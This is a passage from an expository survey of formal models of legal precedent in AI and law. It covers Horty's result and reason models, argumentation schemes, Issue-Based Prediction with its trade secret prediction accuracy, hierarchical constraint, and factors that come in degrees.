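- Bryce had a nondisclosure agreement. Mason's security measures substitute for it, although this is a weak reply, since Bryce had taken security measures as well.
- The products in Bryce were identical. Mason has no answer.

The last distinction defeats the argument, but the jury actually found for Mason and awarded one dollar. Prakken and colleagues suggest that the identity of the drinks may have been too obvious for anyone to record as a factor, in which case the error is in the description of the case.

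In F1, by contrast, each side can downplay every distinction the other raises, as in the CATO example, so the plaintiff's argument from c1 and the defendant's from c2 both withstand the undercutting attacks. The two arguments rebut each other, so neither enters the grounded extension unless someone prefers one of them.

The reconstruction thus shows where a judge has a choice. A preference can settle a clash between opposite conclusions but can't dismiss a distinction, which needs an answer. Prakken and colleagues also prove that the accepted conclusions never contradict each other. ASPIC+ accommodates other kinds of argument, so a party can oppose a precedent by appealing to authority or to the purpose of a law, without first rewriting the precedent as ordinary rules.

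The schemes give some replies too much weight. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* criticizes explanations built from them for presenting substitutions and cancellations as equally good, even when one is clearly better. In CATO, the strength of such a reply depended on how close the factors were in the hierarchy. Prakken and colleagues recognize a related problem. Information that competitors already know is worse for a plaintiff than information they could look up, so a precedent that the plaintiff won despite the milder factor gives doubtful support in a case with the more serious one.

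Later versions address some of these gaps. In *Argumentation Schemes for Reasoning about Factors with Dimensions*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues add schemes for factors that come in degrees. In *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2022) apply the citation scheme to one issue at a time, such as whether the plaintiff maintained secrecy, so that a strength on one issue can't make up for a weakness on another. They also let a party dispute whether a factor is present, as when a defendant objects that the plaintiff's security measures were too weak to count.

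## Horty's result and reason models: when an outcome is forced

John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, took up the idea that precedents rank reasons and used it to define when a court still has a choice. The definition has two versions. In the result model, a precedent binds through its facts and outcome alone, while in the reason model it binds through the reason the court gave.

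*A factor-based definition of precedential constraint* (Horty and Bench-Capon, 2012) compares the reason model with earlier work in AI and law. Unlike Prakken and Sartor, Horty draws only the winning side's rule from a precedent and defines priorities between sets of factors instead of between rules.

### The result model

Let s be one side and t the other. Let X be the facts of a precedent and F the facts of the focus case, and write Xˢ for the factors in X that favor s. The focus case is forced for s if s won some precedent in which

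Xˢ ⊆ Fˢ and Fᵗ ⊆ Xᵗ.

This definition formalizes the a fortiori inference by requiring that the focus case have all of the precedent's factors for s and no new factors against s. The model permits an outcome unless the opposite outcome is forced.

Under c1, the plaintiff must win any case that has deception and security measures and no defendant factors beyond "obtainable elsewhere" and "disclosed". Under c2, the defendant must win any case that has both of those defendant factors and no plaintiff factor beyond bribery.

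The number of factors on each side doesn't affect whether a precedent forces an outcome. In a case with deception, security measures and a reverse-engineerable product, the defendant has only one factor, compared with two in c1. But that factor was not present in c1, so c1 doesn't settle the case. Horty and Bench-Capon defend this by arguing that one factor may easily outweigh several. The number of factors also depends partly on how the analyst divides up the facts.

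*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) relates the result model to a view the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart put forward in 1930. Goodhart held that a precedent stands for the connection between its material facts and its outcome, and he gave little weight to how the court worded its reasons. His approach is convenient when that wording is missing or careless. But most legal theorists think a court's reasons affect what its decision binds later courts to do, and the result model leaves those reasons out.

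### The reason model

In the reason model, a precedent consists of its facts X, a reason R and a winner s. The reason is a set of factors from X, all favoring s, that the court judged together sufficient to outweigh the factors favoring the other side. In Prakken's version of the running example, the reason in c1 is deception alone, and the reason in c2 is that the information was obtainable elsewhere and disclosed.

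Each precedent implies a priority ordering. A set of factors V for the winner ranks above a set of factors U for the loser if

R ⊆ V and U ⊆ Xᵗ.

So under c1, {deceived} ranks above {obtainable elsewhere, disclosed}, and above either of those factors alone, because the court held that deception was enough even though both were present. The court also knew about the security measures but did not rely on them, so c1 implies nothing about how security measures alone compare with disclosure. Under c2, {obtainable elsewhere, disclosed} ranks above {bribed}.

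The ordering of a case base consists of all these rankings. A case base is inconsistent if it ranks one set above another and also ranks the second above the first. A court may decide the focus case for s on the basis of a reason R if adding that decision leaves the case base consistent. The outcome s is forced if no reason available to t would let a court decide for t consistently.

Two decisions for opposite sides contradict each other exactly when the facts of each include the reason given in the other. The facts of c1 include the reason from c2, since the information in c1 was also obtainable elsewhere and disclosed. But nobody was deceived in c2, so its facts don't include the reason from c1, and the two precedents are consistent.

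If a new case has the same factors as c1 except for the security measures, leaving deceived, obtainable elsewhere and disclosed, the plaintiff must win under the reason model. To decide for the defendant, the court would have to cite one or both of the defendant's factors. Both were already present in c1, and the reason for that decision, deception, is present in the new case, so any judgment for the defendant would contradict c1. The result model leaves this case open because one of the plaintiff's factors is missing.

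Sometimes the precedents leave the outcome open but restrict the reason. Suppose we add security measures to the facts of c2, so that the case has bribery, security measures, availability elsewhere and disclosure. Either side may win, but the plaintiff can't win because of the bribe alone, since c2 ranks the two defendant factors above it. A court that finds for the plaintiff has to cite the security measures, alone or together with the bribe. The reason model represents distinguishing by requiring a court that departs from an applicable precedent to give a reason containing at least one factor absent from that precedent.

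The reason the court gives determines how its decision constrains later courts. If it finds for the plaintiff because of the security measures alone, a later plaintiff who took such measures must win against the same two defendant factors, with or without a bribe. If it cites both the measures and the bribe, the precedent forces that result only when both are present. Horty and Bench-Capon note that a court unsure whether a single factor is strong enough can add others to its reason, which commits later courts to less.

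Neither c1 nor c2 forces an outcome in F1, which involves bribery, security measures, reverse-engineerability and disclosure. Nobody was deceived, so c1's reason is missing, and the information was not obtainable elsewhere, so c2's reason is incomplete. A court can therefore decide F1 for either side, on any reason the facts supply, without contradicting either case.

### Why a shorter reason binds more cases

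Each factor in a reason is a condition that a later case must meet before the precedent applies. A court that cites fewer factors therefore binds more cases. The table compares the two models on the same precedents.

| Focus case | Result model | Reason model, with "deceived" as the reason in c1 |
|---|---|---|
| deceived, bribed, measures, disclosed | Plaintiff | Plaintiff |
| deceived, obtainable elsewhere, disclosed | Open | Plaintiff |
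| deceived, disclosed | Open | Plaintiff |
| deceived, measures, reverse-engineerable | Open | Open |
| F1: bribed, measures, reverse-engineerable, disclosed | Open | Open |
| bribed, obtainable elsewhere, reverse-engineerable, disclosed | Defendant | Defendant |

In the reason model, c1 forces the outcome in 16 fact situations instead of eight. Under the shorter reason, the plaintiff no longer needs to have taken security measures, but c1 still doesn't force a decision for the plaintiff if the new case has a defendant factor that was absent from c1. A reverse-engineerable product therefore leaves the fourth case open in both models.

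The reason model forces more outcomes than the result model only if a missing factor is treated as neutral. If we record CATO's defendant factor "no security measures" in the second case of the table, the defendant has a factor that was not in c1. The court may rely on it, so the outcome is no longer forced. If the absence of each factor that favored the precedent's winner counted for the loser, any case that lacked one would also contain a new opposing factor, and the reason model would force only what the result model forces. Mullins cites recent work by Gabriel Broughton in which one plausible way of adding such "negative factors" has this effect. Horty suggested deciding separately for each factor whether its absence should count.

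So far, each decision has had exactly one reason. Horty and Bench-Capon adopt this as a simplification. They acknowledge that a judge may give several rules or none, and that judges who agree on the winner may disagree about why. In 2015 the philosopher Adam Rigoni proposed letting a decision carry more than one rule, partly to handle overdetermined cases, in which any one of several grounds would have been enough.

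Suppose the court in c1 had said that either deception or security measures alone would have sufficed. If we record only deception, we lose half of the ruling. Recording the two together as one reason is worse, because the ruling would then bind only in cases that have both. If we record them as two separate reasons, a later plaintiff who can show either one alone must win against disclosure.

We could get the same rankings in the original model by entering c1 twice, once with each reason. For overdetermined cases, then, Rigoni's objection concerns how to record a decision and doesn't require changing the definition of constraint. Decisions by divided courts are harder to record. If two judges find for the plaintiff because of the deception, two because of the security measures, and one dissents, neither reason has a majority, and entering both would overstate what the court decided. Rigoni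 also discusses "framework" precedents, which establish how later courts should approach a question without settling who wins. A model that links factors directly to outcomes cannot represent them.

### A test by relevant differences

The definition of a forced outcome in the reason model refers to every reason a court might give for the other side. Prakken proves that we don't have to try them all. Call these the relevant differences between a precedent for s and the focus case:

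- factors in the precedent's reason that the focus case lacks
- factors against s in the focus case that the precedent lacked

If the case base is consistent, the focus case is forced for s exactly when some precedent for s has no relevant differences from it.

One direction follows from the check above. If there are no relevant differences, the focus case contains the precedent's reason, and every factor the court could cite for t was already present in the precedent. Any judgment for t therefore contradicts the precedent.

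For the other direction, suppose that s is forced, so that every judgment for t creates an inconsistency. Consider the most cautious one, which cites all of the factors for t. The case base was consistent before, so this new decision must clash with some precedent for s. There must then be a set V of factors for s and a set U of factors for t that the two decisions rank in opposite ways. By the definition of the ordering,

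R ⊆ V ⊆ Fˢ and Fᵗ ⊆ U ⊆ Xᵗ.

The focus case contains the precedent's reason and has no factor for t that the precedent lacked. So there are no relevant differences between the two cases.

Under the result model, a precedent forces an outcome only if the focus case contains all of the winner's factors from the precedent, while the reason model requires only the factors in the court's reason. Horty proved that if every court cites every factor in the winner's favor, the two models force the same outcomes. If some courts cite fewer, the reason model still forces everything that the result model forces, and it may force more.

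A consistent case base cannot force both outcomes, because two precedents that forced opposite outcomes would already contradict each other. If the case base is already inconsistent, no new decision can make it consistent, so the definition counts both outcomes as forced in every case. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* generalizes the reason model to avoid this.

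Another consequence is easier to miss. Whenever an outcome is forced, a single precedent forces it, and precedents never combine to force a result that none of them forces alone. Suppose a third court finds for a plaintiff because of a bribe although the product was reverse-engineerable. We can now form a chain:

{deceived} > {obtainable elsewhere, disclosed} > {bribed} > {reverse-engineerable}

In Bench-Capon's 1999 account, a plaintiff who was deceived must win against a defendant whose only factor is reverse-engineerability, because a path of rankings is enough to settle a case. But in the reason model the case is open, because no court has compared deception with reverse-engineerability directly. Horty and Bench-Capon acknowledge that the earlier account gives a stronger ordering.

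The weaker ordering is easier to defend when the rankings in the chain come from different courts, because preferences pooled from several people can be cyclic even when each person's preferences are transitive. If a single decision maker produced all three rankings, it would be odd not to combine them by transitivity.

### Outweighing or excluding

Horty's model grew out of the legal philosopher Grant Lamond's 2005 proposal that precedents bind through reasons. But Lamond thought a precedent gives later courts a "protected" reason rather than a ranking of weights. A protected reason is a reason to decide one way together with a reason not to act on certain considerations against it. The later judge in a case like c1 would leave disclosure out of the deliberation, instead of weighing it and finding it lighter than deception.

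Horty and Bench-Capon reply that they could define constraint without reasons of this kind. They also see a technical problem. As they read Lamond, each precedent has a list of facts that courts have found insufficient to defeat its reason, and the list grows whenever a court follows the precedent. Suppose that after c1 another court finds for a plaintiff because of deception, even though the product could be reverse-engineered. The list for deception now contains availability elsewhere, disclosure and reverse-engineerability. A third plaintiff was also deceived, but had disclosed the secret *and* sold a product that could be reverse-engineered. Both facts are on the list, so it seems the plaintiff must win. Yet no court has decided whether deception outweighs the two together. The reason model leaves this case open because it ranks sets of factors rather than single factors.

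This objection works only if a precedent excludes single facts, but a precedent could also exclude sets of factors. Mullins showed in 2020 that a precise version of the exclusion view is equivalent to the reason model, so the remaining disagreement is mainly about how a judge should reason toward the result.

The two views can differ once we add the judge's own priorities. Exclusion works like the undercutting attacks in Prakken and Sartor's system, which succeed whatever the priorities are. A judge who thinks disclosure matters far more than deception might set that conviction against the ranking in c1, but an excluded reason stays excluded however important the judge thinks it is. This fits the common law duty to follow even a decision one thinks is wrong. The ranking is enough to determine which cases are forced.

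### Rankings and rewritten rules

Many legal theorists describe precedent as a set of rules that later courts may rewrite within limits. On this account, c1 laid down the rule "if the defendant deceived the plaintiff, the plaintiff wins". A later court may distinguish c1 by adding exceptions to the rule, provided that c1 and any other case that relied on the rule would still come out the same way.

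Horty (2015), in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, proves that this account and the reason model are equivalent, meaning that they allow the same decisions. Two examples show why.

Suppose the defendant in a new case deceived the plaintiff, and the product is reverse-engineerable. The rule from c1 applies, but the court wants to find for the defendant. It rewrites the rule as "if the defendant deceived the plaintiff, the plaintiff wins, unless the product is reverse-engineerable". The product in c1 was not reverse-engineerable, so the plaintiff still wins c1 under the new rule. The reason model also permits this decision, because the court's reason for it, that the product is reverse-engineerable, was absent from c1.

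Now suppose that the plaintiff was deceived and had disclosed the secret. To find for the defendant, the court would have to add the exception "unless the plaintiff disclosed the secret" to the rule. But the plaintiff in c1 had also disclosed the secret, so the rewritten rule would no longer support c1. In the reason model, a decision for the defendant would rank disclosure above deception and contradict c1.

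In general, a court has to rewrite an old rule only if the old reason is present in the new case, and the rewriting fails only if the new reason was present in the old case. The quick check for contradiction consists of these two conditions.

The rule account does not explain why a court that thinks it can improve a rule may do so only by adding exceptions that fit the old cases. The equivalence explains this through the ordering, since any other exception would reverse a comparison that an earlier court had already made. Horty therefore prefers to see courts as gradually building a shared priority ordering as they decide particular disputes.

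The legal theorist Larry Alexander argues that a precedent's rule should bind as a statute does, wherever its conditions hold, until a court with the authority to overrule it does so. He rejects rules that later courts can rewrite, mainly because a court that can change a rule to escape an unwelcome result isn't constrained by it. Distinguishing a precedent then looks like a form of overruling. Strict rules also settle far more outcomes in advance. Under a strict reading of c1, every deceived plaintiff would win, whatever the defendant could show.

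In the running example, if precedents are strict rules, c2 means that the defendant wins whenever the information was obtainable elsewhere and disclosed. Both conditions hold in c1, which the plaintiff won. So the two decisions, with the reasons their courts gave, can't both stand as strict rules, and one of the courts should have foreseen deception or bribery and written an exception. Under the reason model, both decisions can stand as they are, with deception ranked above the two defendant factors and bribery ranked below them.

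The equivalence also shows that rules constrain courts even when courts can rewrite them, since some exceptions are ruled out. Alexander's worry is stronger if it is about how little they constrain. Under the model, a court can distinguish c1 by citing any defendant factor that c1 lacked, however unimportant, and real disputes often include one. Mullins grants that the formal limits on distinguishing are weak and that systems of precedent seem to rely on informal limits as well.

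### When a later court changes the reason

A court could also narrow the rule in c1 to "if the defendant deceived the plaintiff *and the plaintiff took security measures*, the plaintiff wins". This rule still gives the right winner in c1, but the narrowing doesn't rely on anything new in the defendant's favor. It treats a fact that the first court left out of its reason as if that court had needed it.

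In an example from Mullins, an airline refuses to carry a passenger's leashed assistance dog, which poses a safety or hygiene risk. A court holds that the refusal was discrimination because the dog was an assistance animal, despite the risk. Another passenger then arrives with an unleashed assistance dog that poses the same risk. Under the reason model, this passenger must win. A court that wants to avoid that result can say the first decision depended on the dog being both an assistance animal and on a leash. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation.

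Courts narrow precedents in practice. Under the English doctrine of common employment, an injured worker could not hold the employer liable for harm that a fellow employee had caused. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it by reading the old precedents as limited to employees engaged in the same activity.

Formally, the later court replaces the reason R with a larger set of the winner's factors from the same case. Mullins proves that this can't make a consistent case base inconsistent and never frees a court from an outcome that the result model forces. But if courts may enlarge reasons without limit, they can expand every reason to include all of the winner's factors. The reason model then reduces to the result model, and the reasons that courts state have no binding force of their own.

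Horty counts such a reinterpretation as implied overruling, which most courts have no power to do. Mullins agrees that it differs from distinguishing, because distinguishing adds rankings to the case base while reinterpretation removes some. But it is milder than ordinary overruling, which removes all the rankings that came from a case. Mullins therefore calls it "constrained overruling" and sees good reason to reserve it for courts that can also overrule.

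Later decisions that apply the same reason can make it harder to change. Suppose a second court also rules for a passenger because the dog was an assistance animal, and this dog had its own ticket but no leash. If a court must reinterpret related cases in the same way, it can no longer add the leash to the reason, because the second dog didn't have one. Mullins considers making consistent reinterpretation a strict requirement but is more inclined to treat it as a matter of coherence. A court that read the leash into one case and the ticket into the other would look unprincipled, but it would not imply that either case had the wrong winner.

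This concession means that when a court can reinterpret the reasons given in earlier decisions, only the result model sets a hard limit on what it can decide. The stated reasons become guidance that is awkward to ignore. The reason model at full strength describes courts that must accept the reasons of higher courts as stated.

### Open-textured terms and exceptions

Horty's *The Logic of Precedent* (2025) applies the priority ordering to two problems that arise even where the law consists of written rules. One is open texture, which means that ordinary terms leave unsettled whether they apply to new things. The other is making exceptions to general rules.

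Suppose that a park bans vehicles, and a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it has a motor, although it is small and quiet. Here "vehicle" and "not a vehicle" replace the two sides, and the moped's features replace the factors. An electric scooter that is also small and quiet must count as a vehicle, since it has a motor, which is the reason the court gave, and no new feature that counts against this. The user of a motorized wheelchair cannot walk, and the court did not weigh this feature against having a motor, so whether the wheelchair is a vehicle remains open. Each new ruling makes the term a little more definite without anyone having to write a full definition.

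Exceptions can work in the same way if we treat the rule as a reason that other reasons may outweigh. Suppose a court allows an ambulance into the park because of an emergency. It has ranked the emergency above the ban. If a private car later drives in to fetch an injured child, the same reason applies, so the court must allow that too unless it can point to a reason against entry that was absent the first time, such as a crowd on the path.

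## Issue-Based Prediction, and constraint through intermediate conclusions

Horty's two models compare whole cases, whereas a lawyer would usually begin by breaking a trade secret claim into the separate points that the plaintiff must establish. Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), a program that Stefanie Brüninghaus and Kevin Ashley presented in 2003, does the same to predict who will win. Its results later became an argument for changing the models of constraint so that precedents bind on each point separately.

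### How IBP reaches a prediction

IBP's starting point is a rule drawn from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law, and from a uniform statute that most states have adopted:

- The plaintiff wins if the information was a trade secret and the defendant misappropriated it.
- Information is a trade secret if it was valuable and the plaintiff maintained its secrecy.
- Misappropriation means either using improper means, or using the information in breach of a confidential relationship.

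This leaves five issues: value, secrecy, improper means, use, and confidential relationship. In *HYPO's Legacy*, Bench-Capon lists where each of CATO's factors belongs. The six factors of the running example pair up as in CATO's hierarchy, and the two about whether others could get the information now bear on value. Some factors bear on two issues. IBP takes the factors of a new case as given, from a human analyst or from a companion program that reads case summaries, and proceeds as follows:

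1. It finds the issues that the factors raise.
2. If all the factors on an issue favor one side, that side wins the issue.
3. If they conflict, IBP retrieves the precedents that contain all of the new case's factors on that issue. Its hypothesis is that the side that won most of these precedents wins the issue.
4. If some of the retrieved precedents went the other way, IBP tries to explain them away. It can discount an exception whose winner had an especially strong factor that the new case lacks. If an exception remains, IBP abstains on the issue.
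5. If no precedent contains all the factors, IBP drops a factor and searches again.
6. It combines the results for the issues using the rule above.

The exceptions in step 4 arise partly because IBP uses the overall outcome of each precedent, and a plaintiff may have won on secrecy but lost the case for another reason.

Brüninghaus and Ashley measured a factor's strength by how often the side it favors won. With a "knockout" factor, that side's chance of winning is at least 80 percent above its usual level. For example, plaintiffs almost never won if competitors already knew the information. With a "weak" factor, the chance is less than 20 percent above the usual level, and weak factors alone do not raise an issue.

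F1, the open case with bribery, security measures, reverse-engineerability and disclosure, shows how this can change the prediction. Suppose that c1 and c2 are the only precedents. The bribe is the only factor on improper means, so the plaintiff wins that issue. On secrecy, the security measures conflict with the disclosure. Only c1 has both factors, and the plaintiff won it, so the plaintiff wins secrecy too. On value, the only factor is that the product is reverse-engineerable, and a statistic about other lawsuits determines whether that factor is weak. If it is not weak, the defendant wins the issue and therefore the case. If it is, IBP treats value as undisputed and predicts that the plaintiff will win.

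### How well it predicted

Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP on 186 trade secret cases, made up of CATO's 148 and another 38 they had analyzed for the purpose. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2015), in *Evaluating an Approach to Reasoning with Cases Using Abstract Dialectical Frameworks*, reproduce the main results. In the accuracy figures, an abstention counts as a failure.

| Program | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy |
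|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 170 | 15 | 1 | 91.4% |
| Naive Bayes, a standard statistical classifier | 161 | 25 | 0 | 86.5% |
| HYPO, adapted to predict | 127 | 9 | 50 | 68.3% |

A program that learned rules from the cases reached 88 percent accuracy, an adapted CATO reached 77.8 percent, and IBP's legal rule without any precedents reached 72.6 percent. IBP needed both the rule and the precedents, since neither the rule alone nor whole-case comparison alone came close to its accuracy.

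Splitting cases into issues mainly helped IBP make predictions in more cases. The adapted HYPO was right in 93.4 percent of the cases it predicted, slightly more often than IBP, but it made predictions in only 136 cases, against IBP's 185. Overall, IBP got 43 more cases right than HYPO and six more wrong.

The test was easier than forecasting a pending lawsuit because analysts had taken the factors from published opinions, which judges write after deciding who wins.

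### Later predictors

Later programs for the same domain are hard to rank against IBP because most of the case analyses never became public. Researchers at Liverpool worked with 32 cases, of which plaintiffs won 22, so always guessing "plaintiff" would score 69 percent.

Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues turned CATO's factor hierarchy into an abstract dialectical framework, a network of statements in which each statement has its own condition for acceptance. This approach became the ANGELIC method. They wrote the conditions by hand as ordered tests with a default. For example, the defendant counts as having used the information if the products were identical, if the plaintiff's secret gave the defendant a competitive advantage, or if an employee brought tools along. If none of these applies, independent development shows that the defendant did not use it. If that factor is absent too, the default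 is that the defendant did.

The first version used no precedents and got 25 of the 32 cases right. All seven errors were cases the plaintiff had won. In five of them the product was reverse-engineerable, and under the conditions, the plaintiff had no way to answer that factor. A refined version got 31 right, but its designers had used errors on these same cases to decide what to change, so its 96.8 percent accuracy is weaker evidence than IBP's 91.4 percent. AGATHA, a program that searches for a theory to explain past cases, got 30 right at best.

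*Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes* (Grabmair, 2017) describes VJAP, a program that implements the Value Judgment Formalism, which also accounts for the values behind trade secret law. VJAP builds a graph of the arguments in each case, weighs how the facts affect those values, and compares the balance with the trade-offs in precedents. It then predicts the outcome from a confidence measure computed over the graph. VJAP can therefore use a precedent because it involved a similar trade-off, whereas IBP only looks for precedents with the same factors.

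### Binding issue by issue

Prediction and constraint are different tasks, but models of constraint have a worse form of HYPO's problem. CATO's 26 factors allow about 67 million (2²⁶) fact situations, and any new opposing factor lets a court distinguish a precedent. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, propose applying the reason model to each issue separately and combining the results with IBP's rule. A difference on one issue then no longer weakens a precedent on another.

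They illustrate this with Mason, the case of the bartender's cocktail recipe, and two earlier cases that plaintiffs won. In K and G, the uniqueness of an oil tool company's product outweighed the fact that others could reverse-engineer it. In National Instruments, the plaintiff had revealed the secret in negotiations, but the defendant knew it was confidential. Mason's cocktail was unique but could be reverse-engineered, and Mason revealed the recipe in negotiations to someone who knew it was confidential.

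In the whole-case reason model, neither precedent forces a win for Mason. The disclosure in negotiations distinguishes K and G, and reverse-engineerability distinguishes National Instruments. When the issues are considered separately, K and G settles value and National Instruments settles the confidential relationship. Nobody contested the other issues, so the two precedents together force a win for Mason, whereas in the whole-case model the constraint must come from a single precedent.

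Courts seem to use precedents this way. The court in Mason cited earlier decisions to show that a recipe can be a trade secret even if others could easily duplicate it, without comparing the rest of their facts. Bench-Capon and Atkinson also point out that IBP made a prediction in 99.5 percent of cases, compared with 73.1 percent for a whole-case system. This supports their proposal less directly, because IBP only predicts outcomes, which it does by following the majority of the relevant precedents.

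Constraint by issue can also force a result in F1, which *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* discusses under the name "Bribed". The bribe establishes improper means. The plaintiff in c1 could not have won the case without winning on secrecy, so c1 establishes that security measures outweigh disclosure. The issue of value requires a third precedent, Mason. The court there seems to have relied on Mason's security measures, not on the drink's uniqueness, when it dismissed the objection that others could duplicate the recipe. If so, security measures also outweigh reverse-engineerability, and the plaintiff in F1 must win. Adding Mason to the case base would not affect F1 in the whole-case model, because the plaintiff in F1 disclosed the secret to outsiders and Mason did not.

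This result depends on an analyst's choice about which issues security measures count toward. IBP counts them only toward secrecy. On that assignment, the plaintiff in F1 has no factor on value and loses. But then c1 cannot be explained, because its plaintiff won even though the only factor on value was that the information was obtainable elsewhere. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* therefore counts security measures toward value as well. The change is reasonable, but it turns the plaintiff's loss in F1 into a forced win.

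Dividing a case into issues can also undo results that the whole-case model forces. Suppose a plaintiff was deceived, but had disclosed the secret, had taken no security measures, and had information that was obtainable elsewhere. If the reason in c1 was deception alone, this plaintiff must win in the whole-case model. But deception bears only on the issue of improper means. The plaintiff has no factor to offset disclosure on the issue of secrecy or availability on the issue of value, and so loses both issues and the case. Under IBP's rule, deception alone could not have been the full reason for c1.

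In trade secret law, the issues come from the Restatement. In other areas, they can come from a "framework" precedent of the kind Rigoni described. In Lemon v. Kurtzman (1971), for instance, the United States Supreme Court set out a three-part test for state aid to religious schools, and later courts could treat each part as an issue.

### How many precedents would be enough

A complete set of precedents is feasible if precedents bind issue by issue. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* arranges the trade secret issues in a tree of 16 nodes, each with at most five children. A node with five children that are each present or absent has 2⁵, or 32, possible combinations, so 32 decisions would settle it even under the result model. Most nodes need far fewer, and the combinations for all 16 nodes total 152. Some combinations cannot occur, such as restrictions on disclosures that nobody made,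 and some precedents settle more than one node. Bench-Capon concludes that fewer than 150 precedents would settle the whole tree.

IBP's collection of 186 cases was larger than that, but the calculation assumes one suitable decision for each combination. Courts decide whichever disputes people bring, so the collection may contain many decisions on common conflicts and none on rare ones. The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees which factors are present.

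### Constraint at every level of a hierarchy

A hierarchy with several layers of intermediate factors allows precedents to bind at each of them. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint*, extend the result model in this way. Base factors come from the facts. An intermediate conclusion p holds in the focus case F if the facts already include it, or if a court reached p in some precedent G and two conditions hold:

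- Everything that supported p in G is present in F, or the case base forces it there.
- Everything against p that is present or forced in F was also present in G.

The definition is recursive, but each step moves down the hierarchy, so the recursion ends at the base factors. If there are no intermediate factors, the definition gives the same results as Horty's result model.

Suppose that in one precedent the plaintiff won because there was a confidential relationship and the information was a trade secret. A new plaintiff can show a confidential relationship and efforts to maintain secrecy, but no court has decided whether the new information is a trade secret. In a second precedent, a court held that similar efforts made the information a trade secret although it was known or available. The second precedent forces the intermediate conclusion that the new information is a trade secret, and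 the first then forces a decision for the new plaintiff. The second precedent helps the new plaintiff even if the plaintiff in that case lost on some other ground.

New precedents can also reopen a settled case, which never happens in the flat result model. In a variant of the example, the information in the second precedent was neither known nor available. The new plaintiff still wins, as long as nothing establishes that the new information is known or available. If a third court then holds that information like the new plaintiff's counts as "known or available", this adds a point against the new plaintiff, so the second precedent no longer applies and the outcome is open again.

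Canavotto and Horty developed a hierarchical version of the reason model in the same year. Bench-Capon (2023) recounts in *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint* that they found it can disagree with the flat model in both directions. Their examples use letters for factors, but trade secret factors can replace them. Suppose security measures and nondisclosure agreements each support the intermediate factor "protection", which favors the plaintiff. Suppose also that reverse-engineerability and availability elsewhere each support "availability", which favors the defendant, and that a unique product counts against availability.

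| Precedent won by the plaintiff | New case | Flat model | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| measures, reverse-engineerable | nondisclosure agreement, obtainable elsewhere | Open | Plaintiff |
| measures, unique product, reverse-engineerable | measures, reverse-engineerable | Plaintiff | Open |

In the first row, the two cases share no base factors, so the flat model cannot compare them. But both contain protection and availability, and the earlier court ranked protection higher. In the second row, the earlier court's reason in the flat model was security measures, which are also present in the new case. In the hierarchical model, the product's uniqueness prevented a finding of availability in the precedent. The new product is not unique, so the new court must weigh protection against availability for the first time.

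### Should intermediate factors only explain?

Bench-Capon argues that intermediate factors should play no part in constraint. He thinks the second row rests on a misreading of the precedent. Uniqueness was the answer to the point about reverse engineering, and no court compared security measures with reverse-engineerability on their own. It is therefore safest to record the two plaintiff factors together as the reason. The flat model then leaves the new case open too, so the disagreement disappears.

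His objection to the first row is more serious, and he supports it with two real cases. Mason had taken security measures and won, although others could reverse-engineer the recipe. In MBL v. Diekman, the plaintiff had also taken security measures, but competitors already knew the information, and the defendant won. If reverse-engineerability and competitors' knowledge both count as availability, the Mason decision ranks protection above availability, and the court in MBL must find the information valuable. A court would understandably refuse, because security measures achieve little once competitors have the secret. The flat model accommodates both decisions by ranking competitors' knowledge above security measures and security measures above reverse-engineerability.

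The decision in MBL counts against the hierarchical model because it looks right. Contradicting the model would not be enough, since courts sometimes disobey precedent. Van Woerkom and colleagues deliberately leave out CATO's distinction between strong and weak links, so once two cases share an intermediate factor, how strongly the facts support that factor makes no difference.

Defenders of hierarchical constraint would only move the problem up a level by putting competitors' knowledge in its own group. CATO's hierarchy does separate information that is known from information that is available elsewhere, but it groups both under "known or available" at the next level. Bench-Capon accepts that grouping would be harmless if the factors in a group were equally strong. But only a court decision on the new combination could justify treating them as equal, and that decision would then be a precedent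 about the base factors.

He still wants intermediate factors in explanations. "Security measures outweigh reverse-engineerability" correctly describes Mason but doesn't explain why the two conflicted. The court had to decide whether the protection was sufficient given how available the information was. That question is about the intermediate factors, and the base factors determine the answer.

This position creates a problem for his earlier calculation. The 16-node tree treats obtainable information as a single child of value, whether competitors know it or could merely work it out. It also lets security measures outweigh that child on the authority of Mason, the inference that MBL contradicts. Without intermediate factors, a complete set of precedents has to cover the base factors of each issue directly. In Bench-Capon and Atkinson's grouping, the five issues have between five and seven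 factors each, which gives 320 combinations. That is about twice as many as in the tree but far fewer than 67 million, so most of the reduction comes from separating the issues.

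## The fiscal domicile example: facts that come in degrees

Prakken and Sartor's tax dispute depends on facts that come in degrees, which the factor models can't represent. A person has moved abroad for some time, and a court must decide whether their fiscal domicile, roughly the country where they count as resident for tax, has changed. One relevant feature is how many months they spent abroad, and Horty later added the share of their income that they earned there. The higher either value is, the more it favors "change" over "no change".

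### What a cut-off hides

Prakken and Sartor turned the length of the stay into two factors, "long duration" for change and "short duration" for no change. Bench-Capon objects that someone must then decide where "long" begins. If the line is at 18 months, stays of 19 and 60 months look identical, while stays of 17 and 19 months favor opposite sides. If a taxpayer who was away for 19 months cites a precedent about a 60-month stay, the tax authority can't reply that the new stay was less than a third as long.

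Legislation sometimes sets the line. Bench-Capon's example is the British rule on "ordinary residence", which required three years. Otherwise courts have to find the line case by case, and a whole dispute may depend on where it falls. HYPO's dimensions were useful because the program could look for precedents close to the line. The line can also depend on other facts. When Bench-Capon wrote in 1999, British women could draw a state pension at 60 and men at 65.

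A cut-off does no harm when the law asks only whether someone has passed it. A woman of 59 could not draw the pension, however closely she resembled a successful claimant of 60. Many features are like this. Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Dimensions and Values for Reasoning with Legal Cases* (2017), point out that in 10 of HYPO's 13 dimensions only the two extreme values mattered. Degrees matter when strength on one point can make up for weakness on another.

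### The result model with dimensions

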